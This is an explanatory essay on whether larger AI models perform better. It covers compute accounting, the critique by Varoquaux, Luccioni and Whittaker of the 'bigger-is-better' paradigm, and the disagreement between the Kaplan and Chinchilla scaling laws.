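# Are bigger AI models better? The case against scale as the main route to progress, and the evidence

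## What does it mean to say that bigger AI models are better?

Scaling an AI model means trying to improve it by making it larger, training it on more data and using more computation. The practice is old, but it became something like a doctrine after May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor and able to do much that the older model could not. Many people in the field now assume that bigger models are better. Others disagree, including Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), who argue in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that this belief is scientifically fragile and has harmful consequences.

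"Bigger" can refer to several quantities, and people who agree about one may disagree about another.

### Parameters, loss and compute

A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. Text enters the formula as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in the text the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The parameters start as random numbers. A training program then feeds the model some text, compares the probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Developers call this broad first stage pre-training.

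Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. Researchers average this over text they kept out of the training data, and a lower average is better. Whether a model with a lower loss is also more capable in some wider sense is a separate question.

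Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into training, and researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for it which is easy to derive. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. With N parameters, that makes 2N operations. To learn from the token, the program also has to work backwards through the network and find out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The sum is 6N per token, so for a training text of D tokens

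training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

The rule is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues don't count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers at the start as part of N. They also omit a term from the compute that grows with the length of the passage, because it was small for the models they studied.

GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that by 6 × 175 billion gives about 300 billion tokens of training text.

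Inference compute is the arithmetic done each time someone uses the finished model. The model is no longer learning, so it needs only about two operations per parameter (2N) for each token it reads or writes, or about 350 billion for GPT-3. Training takes about three times as much compute per token, so inference compute matches training compute once the model has processed three times its training text, which is about 900 billion tokens for GPT-3. A popular model can process that much text, and after that its size adds more to inference compute than it did to training compute.

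A model with 17.5 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens needs about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the same training compute as GPT-3, but it is a tenth of the size and takes a tenth as much compute to produce each answer. A lot of the quarrel over scale comes from people using the word for different quantities. Someone who says that "scale" explains how good the smaller model is may mean training compute, while a listener who takes it to mean the number of parameters will think the statement is plainly false.

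### Total and active parameters

Even a model's parameter count can mean two things. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component that picks a few of them for each token. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are the smaller share it uses for any one token.

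A mixture-of-experts model might have a trillion parameters, with 50 billion active for each token. All the parameters have to be in memory because any expert may be needed next, so at two bytes per parameter, a common precision, the model would need 2,000 gigabytes. But N in the compute formula would be 50 billion. The model would therefore be nearly six times as big as GPT-3 measured by memory, but less than a third as big measured by arithmetic per token. The total parameter count matters a great deal for the price of hardware, while the active count is the better guide to the compute used per answer.

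Advocates of scaling noticed early that parameter counts could be misleading. The essayist Gwern, one of the best-known advocates, wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the parameter counts of mixture-of-experts models were "unimpressive" to anyone who understood them. He also predicted that dense models would not get larger than Google's PaLM, and that later models of about that size would improve because their developers trained them more fully. He expected scaling to continue even if parameter counts stopped growing.

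### Where the belief came from

The usual starting point is AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects in photographs, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). In that year's ImageNet contest, a program could offer five labels for each picture. Their entry left out the right one for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The basic network trained for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs) with 1.2 million labelled images. It had 60 million parameters and 650,000 artificial neurons, or "units", which Grosse lists in *CSC321 Lecture 12* as a separate measure of a network's size. Krizhevsky and his co-authors expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Varoquaux and colleagues see that sentence as a source of the belief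 that bigger is better.

The sentence is about chips and data, but the paper also reports that results improved as the researchers enlarged the network and trained it longer. Removing any one of the convolutional layers, the parts that detect visual patterns, made the results worse, although each held no more than 1% of the parameters. Removing one of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about 2%. The location of the parameters evidently mattered as well as their number. The researchers also relied on new methods. In a test on a smaller network, a simpler formula for the artificial neurons reached the same training error six times faster. The 2017 reissue of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* included an epilogue that called the large labelled dataset the essential missing ingredient. It attributed later improvements, a further threefold fall in error by 2015,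 to better hardware, more layers and many technical advances. AlexNet is good evidence that chips, data, size and method can together produce a large improvement, but it does not show how much each contributed.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a much broader conclusion from seventy years of AI research. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps for a while, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use ever cheaper computation eventually overtake these programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat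 programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's essay recommends two methods, search and learning, because both can absorb more computation as it becomes available. It never mentions parameters or model size, though people often mistakenly cite it as an argument for larger models. By his account, learning played no large part in his first example, the chess program of 1997, so that program was not a big trained model. It used its computation to search during play, which would now be called inference compute. A small model that searches for a long time before it answers fits his lesson as well as an enormous one that answers at once. A small model beating a large one is therefore evidence against Sutton only if it won because its makers had built their own knowledge of the task into it.

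The version of the belief that is specifically about model size came with GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern was struck that OpenAI had taken a plain, already dated design, made it 117 times larger than GPT-2, and produced a model that could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. From this and similar cases he argued for the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge, on this view, because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

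Gwern also offered a conjecture about what happens in training to explain this. He suggested that a network memorises fragments of text or relies on superficial patterns when it can. For example, it can store thousands of worked additions in the space that the general procedure for adding would take up, so memorising is easier on a small body of text. It can't store all the additions in text from the whole internet, and learning the procedure then takes less space. On this account, larger is better only if there is enough data and compute to push the network past the easy solutions, a condition that people tend to drop when they repeat the slogan.

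### Four claims under one slogan

"Bigger is better" can stand for at least four claims:

1. A larger model does better than a smaller one, if all else is equal.
2. Most past progress in AI came from scale.
3. Scale will be the main source of further progress.
4. The gains from scale are worth their cost.

In the first, "all else" cannot be entirely equal, because the formula above ties parameters, data and compute together. A larger model uses more compute than a smaller one if both train on the same text, and it trains on less text if both get the same compute. When the text is the same, the claim has good support. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, so long as the supply of data is not the limit. When the compute is the same, the question is how best to divide it between parameters and data, and the answer need not favour the larger model.

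Suppose a firm that translates technical manuals has a model with 10 billion parameters. Its head of research trains another with 20 billion on the same text, and the loss falls by 5%, so she has every reason to accept the first claim. She may also know from her records that most of the firm's improvement over the years came from cleaner text and better training methods. She may expect the next improvement to come from having professional translators correct the output. And she may decide against using the larger model, because every page would take twice the computation and her customers can't see the difference. She can therefore reject the other three claims without contradicting the first.

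Varoquaux and colleagues grant that scale is useful in some cases, but deny that it is what drives improvement or that it justifies its cost. An online forecast from the GPT-3 years, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that people would make wonderful new things with larger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. That position was coherent, whether or not the prediction was right.

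The four claims also need different evidence. Testing the first requires experiments that vary size and keep other things as constant as possible. The second requires an accounting of the past, and the third requires a forecast. The fourth depends on prices and on what people value, so measurements of loss can't settle it alone. For example, a curve of loss against size is evidence for the first claim, but defending the budget for a new data centre also requires evidence for the fourth.

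Some versions of the belief may be untestable. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that test loss falls as a power law of training compute, meaning that each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. This can be tested, and it would be false if the loss stopped falling as compute increased. (The paper puts the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, a range that looks too narrow, since Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a value of 0.05 for language models.) The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge abruptly and unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can test this in its present form, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If an expected ability fails to appear, a defender can always reply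 that the model was not yet large enough.

Their terms differ from Gwern's, which can confuse anyone who reads both. Gwern's "weak scaling hypothesis", which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, is the view that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, and that large amounts of compute help in the search.

Gwern's own essay illustrates their complaint well. He calculated from the published curves that training a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute should lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. But he said he did not know what such a model would be able to do, and that as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

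Still, the objection is to a hypothesis defined partly by unpredictability. If a forecaster specifies an ability, a test and an amount of compute in advance, the forecast can turn out false, and this is roughly what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to do. They think the choice of test is a harder problem. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is part of the reason for thinking that the tests measure a common ability. Nobody has shown that language models' scores are correlated in the same way, so a high score on an IQ test may mean much less for a model than for a person.

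## What do Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker argue, and how strong is their evidence?

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker posted their paper in September 2024, revised it in March 2025 and published it that year at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. At the time, Varoquaux worked at Inria, France's national computing institute, Luccioni at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and Whittaker at Signal, which makes the messaging app. In the abstract, they say they refute the assumptions that increased scale drives better performance and that every interesting problem in AI requires a large model. Most of the paper describes the harm they think the belief in scale does.

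### The argument

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker argue that researchers have come to prefer scale as the way to set new records on a handful of benchmarks, the standard tests with published scores that define the state of the art. Reviewers then ask everyone else for large experiments. Varoquaux and colleagues cite one reviewer who wondered whether more data and a larger model would make a paper's problem go away, and who asked for a demonstration. Most university groups can't afford one, so they turn to companies for computing power, and those companies profit from the belief that scale is what matters.

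They offer several kinds of evidence against the first assumption. Scores on many benchmarks level off as models grow, and models of about the same size differ as much as models of different sizes do. Design also matters, since decision-tree models predict better and run faster than neural networks on tables of business data. So does training. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings, and better fine-tuning (a later round of training for a particular use) can improve such a model a great deal without making it larger.

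The embedding result is the cleanest of these because size stays the same while something else changes. It shows that size is not the only source of improvement. The variation among models of similar size shows this too, but it doesn't show that size has no effect, since larger models could still be better on average.

Varoquaux and colleagues also cite Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed 1,527 papers and extrapolated that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet would take 567 times more computation. That is a good argument that further improvement requires much more computation, but it doesn't help to show that performance levels off, since the extrapolation assumes that more computation will keep reducing the error.

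They also correct Sutton's point about ever cheaper computation by pointing out that spending on AI has grown much faster than prices have fallen. The compute used to train a model went from what a gaming console could do in a day in 2013 to more than the largest supercomputers could supply in 2020. If they are right, part of that decade's progress came from budget increases that can't continue forever. This is a reason to doubt that scale will be the main source of future progress, though it may have been in the past.

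The second assumption is much easier to refute because it is about *all* interesting problems, and one counterexample is enough. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker give several from health, education and robotics. But few people would defend this assumption. Someone who believes in scale can accept that a hospital needs only a small program to predict how a patient will do after epilepsy surgery, and still expect the next advance in general-purpose systems to come from a larger model.

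They add that benchmarks exaggerate the benefits of scale. Researchers designed many of them for academic comparison rather than practical use, test questions leak into training data, and models find shortcuts to the right answers. This may all be true, but the evidence that performance levels off also comes from benchmarks, so the same flaws would make it a poor guide to where improvement stops.

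The abstract lists three harms of pursuing scale: the growth in compute is unsustainable, important applications such as health and education are neglected, and power becomes concentrated in a few companies. The body of the paper keeps the first and third but replaces the second with problems of data. Larger datasets are harder to document and audit, they can contain disproportionately more objectionable material, and the demand for them encourages companies to gather more information about people. Varoquaux and colleagues don't expect efficiency to solve the problem of cost, because of the Jevons paradox: when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use more of it in total. For example, after AlexNet showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors, researchers bought many more graphics chips. On power, they point out that three large cloud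 companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and that start-ups pay much of their capital back to cloud providers for computing.

How bad these consequences are depends partly on the first assumption. If the gains from scale have run out, the extra money and electricity are wasted. If they haven't, somebody has to weigh the gains against the harm. Earlier critics of scale mostly argued as if there were such a trade-off.

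### What earlier critics conceded

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, argued that AI researchers cared too much about accuracy and too little about efficiency. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences. At each conference, between 75% and 90% of the papers claimed better accuracy as their main contribution, and at two of the three only 10% and 20% argued for a new result on efficiency. They also proposed a simple formula for the cost of a result:

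cost ∝ E × D × H.

E is the compute needed to process one example, D the number of examples in the training data and H the number of experiments. In a language model, E and D correspond roughly to the parameters and tokens of the compute formula. People easily forget H, because papers often report only the best run. One project at Google trained more than 12,800 networks while searching for a good design.

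Schwartz and colleagues gave the name "Red AI" to research that uses massive computation to get better results, but they thought it valuable. They wrote that a steady gain in performance requires an exponentially larger model. Increasing model size still improved results, but at a falling rate. They left open whether the gains would ever stop.

They also compared versions of one image-recognition network, ResNet, that differed only in the number of layers, and found that a large increase in computation brought only a small gain in accuracy. They use another example to warn against judging a model by its number of parameters. AlexNet has more parameters than the ResNet they compared it with, but it does far less arithmetic for each picture and is much less accurate.

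Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, criticised large language models more harshly but conceded even more about scale. They noted that an older kind of language network had gained little from extra parameters, but that Transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and most models since, had kept improving with larger networks and more data. They asked whether the improvement was worth the risks, and who would bear them. For example, they questioned whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to suffer environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building such models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They also denied that these models understand language, and thought high scores could mislead people into believing that they do. But their main recommendations were to weigh the environmental harm and financial cost first and to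 collect only as much data as one can document, which makes sense even if larger models work very well.

In the third forerunner, *Against Scale*, Hanna and Park (2020) criticised "scale thinking", the conviction in Silicon Valley that a good system is one that can grow without changing its basic elements. They argued that such a system treats workers and users as interchangeable and fails people who don't fit the assumed pattern. Their counterexample was Bed-Stuy Strong, a mutual aid network in Brooklyn whose volunteer programmers chose to support relations between neighbours instead of building software that could expand quickly. Hanna and Park offer no evidence about whether larger models perform better. They share with the 2024 paper a concern about who gains power when growth becomes a goal in itself.

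The 2024 paper repeats most of these concerns, although the conference version cites only the paper by Bender and colleagues. Its main addition is the claim, based largely on one figure, that performance levels off as models grow.

### Performance and size on six benchmarks

The figure has six plots, one for each task. Varoquaux and colleagues gathered the data from contests, leaderboards and an earlier study, and the sources measure scale in different ways:

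| Task | Measure of scale | Origin of the measure | Scores marked on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining organs in medical scans | Graphics memory in use | Contest organisers' measurements | 70 to 90 |
| Finding objects in photographs | Memory to store the model | Calculated from parameters | 30 to 70 |
| Labelling every part of a scene | Memory to store the model | Calculated from parameters | 40 to 60 |
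| Predicting from tables | Training time | Measurements in an earlier study | 25% to 75% of the best score |
| Text embedding | Model size | Public leaderboard | 50 to 60 |
| General language tests | Memory to store the model | Public leaderboard, at two bytes per parameter | 30 to 60 |

They wanted to see how well the best models of each size perform, but had too few models to estimate that reliably. Instead, they fitted the 0.75 quantile, a curve that lies above about three-quarters of the models of a given size. They used a cubic curve, which can rise, flatten and bend again. They estimated its margin of error with the bootstrap. This method refits the curve to many random samples of the original models, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the resulting curves vary.

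They conclude that performance saturates on all six tasks, a stronger finding than the diminishing returns in *Green AI*. The size axes are logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in size covers the same distance. If each tenfold increase added five points to the score, returns would be diminishing in the sense that Schwartz and colleagues meant, but the plot would show a straight line. The curve flattens only if each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

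But the models on a leaderboard differ in more than size. Suppose a laboratory in 2022 trains models of 10 and 100 gigabytes, which score 45 and 55. In 2024 another laboratory with better data trains models of 1 and 10 gigabytes, which score 50 and 60. Each laboratory gained ten points from a tenfold increase in size. But on a plot of all four models, the best score rises from 50 at 1 gigabyte to 60 at 10, then falls to 55 at 100. Someone who drew a curve through these points would conclude there is no reason to go beyond 10 gigabytes.

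The opposite mistake is also possible when the newest models are the largest, because improvements from better methods can be attributed to size. Two of the six plots mark the models' dates, but the fit doesn't adjust for them. The bootstrap doesn't correct this either, because every random draw comes from the same models, with the same mixture of size, method and date.

Both influences appear in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025), which measures how quickly failures become rarer as a model repeatedly attempts a task. It mainly compares models within one family, Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When both are plotted on logarithmic scales, the measure improves with size along a roughly straight line, though the largest models fall slightly short of it. Larger models also tend to do better across different designs, but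 so do newer ones. The largest models' shortfall gives some support to the idea of saturation, but the paper attributes it to the limits of current data and techniques and predicts that it will shrink.

A second problem is that most of these scores have a maximum, such as 100% of answers right, so their curves have to flatten eventually, however steadily the models improve. Suppose each tenfold increase in size doubles the odds of a right answer. A model that starts at 50% then goes to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The gains shrink from 17 points to 3, although the odds double every time, and the last step removes about half of the remaining errors. That step may be worth more than the first to someone who has to check every answer.

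This can explain only part of the figure. It may well apply to the organ scans, where the marked scores go up to 90. It certainly applies to the tables, because the plot gives each result as a fraction of the best score, which nothing can exceed. But on the other four tasks the marked scores stop at 60 or 70. Those tasks may have a practical ceiling well below 100, for instance because the people who labelled the photographs disagreed about where an object ends. Someone would have to show where that ceiling is before using it to dismiss the result.

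*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) raises the same problem with capped scores, and adds that mislabelled questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. It therefore estimates a model's ability separately on 18 kinds of demand instead of averaging its scores. Even then, the gain from the second-largest to the largest model was smaller than earlier gains on nearly every kind of demand in both families it examined, Meta's LLaMA models and a set of Qwen models trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

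That is better evidence for diminishing returns than the six plots, because it compares models within a family. But it covers only two families, and the Qwen models were all trained with the same teacher model, which may have limited the largest ones most.

Some other weaknesses matter less than they seem to. For the two vision tasks, Varoquaux and colleagues calculated memory by assuming two bytes per parameter. This multiplies every size in a plot by the same number, which can shift the curve sideways but can't change its shape. It does make comparisons between tasks unreliable. The figure for organ scans is the memory used while the program runs, including the images, whereas the figure for photographs covers only the stored parameters. They also used software to read the organ results from an image of a table, which could introduce errors, but probably not ones that would consistently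 change the curve's shape.

The plot for general language tests has a more serious limitation, because most of the debate is about language models. The last size marked on its axis is 100 gigabytes, or about 50 billion parameters at two bytes each. GPT-3 would need 350 gigabytes. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker write that a language-understanding task could take a model with "hundreds of billions of parameters" and more than 20 gigabytes of memory. But 20 gigabytes holds only about 10 billion parameters, and a model with 200 billion would need 400 gigabytes. The curve flattens at a size that large AI companies passed years ago, so it can't show whether the far larger models they built afterwards were worth building.

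Memory also doesn't measure training compute. A small model sits at the left of the plot however much compute its developer spent on training it. If a small model does well after a long training run, that counts against large models but in favour of large training runs. The six plots therefore test "scale" mostly in the sense of model size. The exception is the plot for tables, which uses training time, but it mainly compares decision trees with neural networks. It shows that a neural network is often the wrong tool for a table, but not whether a larger network would do better than a smaller one.

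The figure supports the claim that someone choosing a model from these leaderboards would often have gained little by picking a larger one. It is weak evidence about what happens when a developer makes a given model larger, and it provides almost no evidence about the most expensive models.

### How fast were models growing?

The argument about cost relies on an estimate of how quickly models were growing. Varoquaux and colleagues took the sizes of notable (highly cited) models from a database run by the research organisation Epoch, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the parameter count from 2018 to 2024. They found that the average model grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, and large models, at the 95th percentile, by a factor of 4.8. They say the price of a gigabyte of memory hardly changed over the same period. If large models kept growing at this rate, they would be 6.5 million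 times bigger in ten years.

GPT-3 provides a way of checking whether it did continue. Six years of growth by a factor of 4.8 multiplies its size by about 12,200, so by mid-2026 a comparable model should have had

175 billion × 4.8⁶ ≈ 2,100 trillion parameters.

Storing the parameters alone would take more than four million gigabytes of memory. Nobody has announced a model close to that size. GPT-3 may have been unusually large for 2020, which would make the calculation's starting point too high, but starting ten times lower still gives over 200 trillion parameters.

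The trend had broken well before 2026. Bender and colleagues list BERT, a Google model, at 340 million parameters in 2019 and Switch-C, also from Google, at 1.57 trillion in 2021. That is an increase of about 4,600 times in roughly two years, or a doubling every two months. Then the record almost stopped moving. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, which it released in 2023, but Harvard Magazine's *The case for maximizing AI models’ efficiency—not size* gives an estimate of 1.8 trillion, only about 15% more than Switch-C. DeepSeek-V3, which came out at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters, less than half as many as Switch-C, and Varoquaux and colleagues themselves call it "very large". (Switch-C and DeepSeek-V3 are mixture-of-experts models, so these are total parameters.)

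A straight line fitted to the whole period averages the climb and the pause. It may still describe the 95th percentile correctly, because that percentile can keep rising for a while after the record stops rising, as more developers catch up with the leaders. But the line is a poor basis for forecasts, and even in 2025 it was misleading to write that large models were "currently doubling" every five months.

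The treatment of missing data adds to the doubt. Many developers don't disclose the size of their models. For nearly all their historical plots, Varoquaux and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate missing numbers from other facts about each model, including its publication date. If the growth estimate includes these values, some of the recent points may lie near the trend partly because the method used that trend to estimate them.

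So the worry about memory is now weaker than the paper suggests. The worry about compute has not necessarily weakened, because training runs can keep growing even when parameter counts don't, as Gwern predicted.

### Refuting an assumption or qualifying it

The paper's argument is more modest than its abstract, which reads like an attack on scaling. In the introduction, Varoquaux and colleagues say they are arguing "not that scale isn't useful, in some cases", only that it gets too much attention and other research too little. In the heading over their main evidence, they call scale "one of many factors that matter", which few people would dispute.

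Varoquaux and colleagues also made some of the wording in the body stronger between versions. In an earlier version they wrote that scale was "not always correlated" with better performance in certain contexts, and in the conference version they wrote "not well correlated". They also changed the statement that the approach does not consistently produce "the best models" to say that it does not consistently produce "model improvements". The plots supporting these claims cover the same six tasks in both versions.

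The embedding models are enough to refute the first assumption if saying that scale "drives" improvement means that nothing else matters. But a collection of leaderboards can't refute the weaker claim that scale has contributed more than anything else, because every model's results reflect both its scale and its method.

The paper's evidence supports the milder claim that scale is one factor among several and that a larger model is not worth having for many tasks. It does not establish whether scale has been the most important factor in the progress of general-purpose language models.

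Later readers have tended to adopt the milder version. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) credits the paper with showing that scale is neither "a sufficient explanation" for better performance nor a prerequisite for all valuable applications. Both statements are true, and even a committed believer in scaling could accept them. An early article about the paper, TechTalks' *The (not so) hidden costs of AI’s “Bigger is Better” paradigm*, was also sympathetic, but noted that even small language models take a lot of compute and data to train. Published replies that dispute the paper's figures are hard to find, perhaps because people who disagree with the abstract find little to object to in the text.

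### The proposed norms

Varoquaux and colleagues end by asking that anyone who presents a large system also test a simpler one for comparison, and that every study report its compute, energy use and memory for training and inference. They also want reviewers to stop asking for experiments that cost more than the ones already in a paper.

The first two proposals are hard to object to. A simple baseline takes little computing power compared with a large model, and without one nobody can tell how much the large model's size contributed to its results. The reporting rule resembles the "price tag" that Schwartz and colleagues had proposed five years earlier. They preferred to count arithmetic operations, because electricity use and running time depend on the hardware and so are hard to compare between laboratories. A conference can enforce such a rule on the papers it accepts, but it can't make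 a company publish the size of a model it releases.

The request to reviewers is more debatable. A doctoral student with one graphics chip may find a way to make a small model's confidence match its accuracy. If a reviewer asks her to repeat the work on a model a hundred times larger, she has to give up or find a company to pay. But the reviewer may have good reason to ask, since a method that works on small models can fail on large ones, or solve a problem that large ones don't have. Varoquaux and colleagues reply that solving a problem that only small models have is still valuable, because it lets people use the small model and save money. That seems right, provided the student claims only to have improved small models.

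Their last proposal is to stop defining the state of the art as the highest score, as is usual now, and define it as a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both performance and compute. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 78, and need 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. The first two are on the frontier, since the first uses the least compute and the second has the highest score. The third is not, because the second scores higher with a tenth of the compute. A researcher could then advance the state of the art by scoring 85 with 100 units, or by scoring 80 with only one. Varoquaux and colleagues think that the first kind of progress gets more attention but that the second deserves as much credit.

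This proposal is compatible with the view that scale still works, since a frontier that rises with compute shows both the improvement and the compute it takes. Such a frontier would also have tested the first assumption better than the six plots did. If a separate frontier were plotted against training compute for each year, the slope of each line would roughly indicate how much more compute improves performance, and the shift from one year's line to the next would roughly indicate how much better methods improve it. The models on each line would still differ in their data and design, though, so isolating the effect of size takes controlled experiments like those of Kaplan and colleagues.

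## What do scaling laws say about making a model larger?

A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of many training runs. Researchers train a series of models with the same design and source of text, but vary their size and the amount of text used to train them. They plot each model's final loss on logarithmic axes, where the points tend to fall near a straight line. They can then extend the line to predict the loss of a larger model that is too expensive to train more than once.

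Kaplan and colleagues did this for Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, using between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. They fitted separate power laws, in which loss fell with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for text and 0.050 for compute, as long as the other quantities were not limiting performance. The shape of the network had little effect on loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

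Kaplan and colleagues also found that returns diminish if only the model or only the amount of training text grows. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid a penalty in performance.

### How to divide a fixed amount of compute

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the parameters (N) has to halve the training text (D). *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, compares the choice to photographing the sky through a telescope, with a larger model as a wider aperture and a longer training run as a longer exposure. Both bring out finer detail, and both draw on the same compute budget.

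Kaplan and colleagues found in their experiments that larger models learned more from each token, so they recommended training a very large model and stopping well before it had learned all it could. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fitted this advice, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter. So did DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

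Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division of compute between model size and training text in three ways. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text so that the total compute stayed the same. For each budget, plotting loss against model size produced a U-shaped curve. Loss was higher at the small end because those models were too small to learn much from all that text, and at the large end because those models had seen too little. The lowest point on each curve marked the best size for that budget, and a line through the nine lowest points showed how the best size grew with compute.

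By this method, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.51. One of the other two methods gave 0.50 for both, and the other gave 0.46 and 0.54. If both exponents are about 0.5, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the text about 3.2 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues had found exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for text.

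Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model with about as much compute as Gopher. They estimated that the best size for that much compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

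This was a demanding test, because the largest of the nine compute budgets was less than a hundredth of Gopher's. However, Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), slightly different tokens and a different mixture of text, which may account for some of the gain, and only two models were trained with this much compute. In a smaller test, at 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of the size predicted to be best by their own law and one of the size predicted by Kaplan's, with the same settings for both. The model sized by their own law had 2.8 billion parameters, against 4.7 billion for the other, and ended with the lower loss.

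Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the best model size grows with every increase in compute, though people sometimes cite Chinchilla as evidence against large models. By one of its estimates, a model with a trillion parameters becomes the best choice at about 220 times Gopher's compute, given 21 trillion tokens of text. The experiment is evidence against adding parameters without adding text, as most developers had been doing. The largest dense model of the time had 530 billion parameters and had trained on only 270 billion tokens.

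### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually to almost zero so that the model can settle by the end of training. Kaplan's team planned nearly all their runs for about 130 billion tokens and used the losses partway through as results for shorter runs. But at 20 billion tokens on such a schedule, the updates are still large, and the loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. This made short runs look worse than they were, so small budgets seemed to call for small models and long runs, and the best size seemed to climb steeply as the budget grew.

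Diogo Almeida, who was working on language-model training at OpenAI when the first law came out, revived this explanation in a 2026 blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, and called the problem a bug. When the learning rate approaches zero, a model stops improving, which can look as if it has nothing more to gain from text. Kaplan and colleagues had written that their results were largely independent of the learning-rate schedule. Almeida thinks this was true for runs of one fixed length, but not for the unlimited text the law was meant to describe. He admits that he missed the problem at the time too. His argument reached many readers through reports like Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, whose headline translates roughly as "OpenAI collapses".

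But Porian, Wortsman and colleagues had already tested the explanation two years before his post. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, they reproduced Kaplan's law and then corrected its method one step at a time. Three corrections brought the law into close agreement with Chinchilla's, and carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

The first correction is to include the compute used by the network's last layer, which calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left it out. This makes little difference in a large model, but one of their small models had 2 layers, each 128 numbers wide, or about 390,000 parameters by their way of counting. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the last layer uses another 128 × 50,257, or about 6.4 million. Running the model therefore took about 17 times as much compute as they had assumed.

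The second correction concerns the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's standard setting was 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should finish training after one billion tokens, before the warm-up ends. The third correction was to tune the optimiser separately for each model size.

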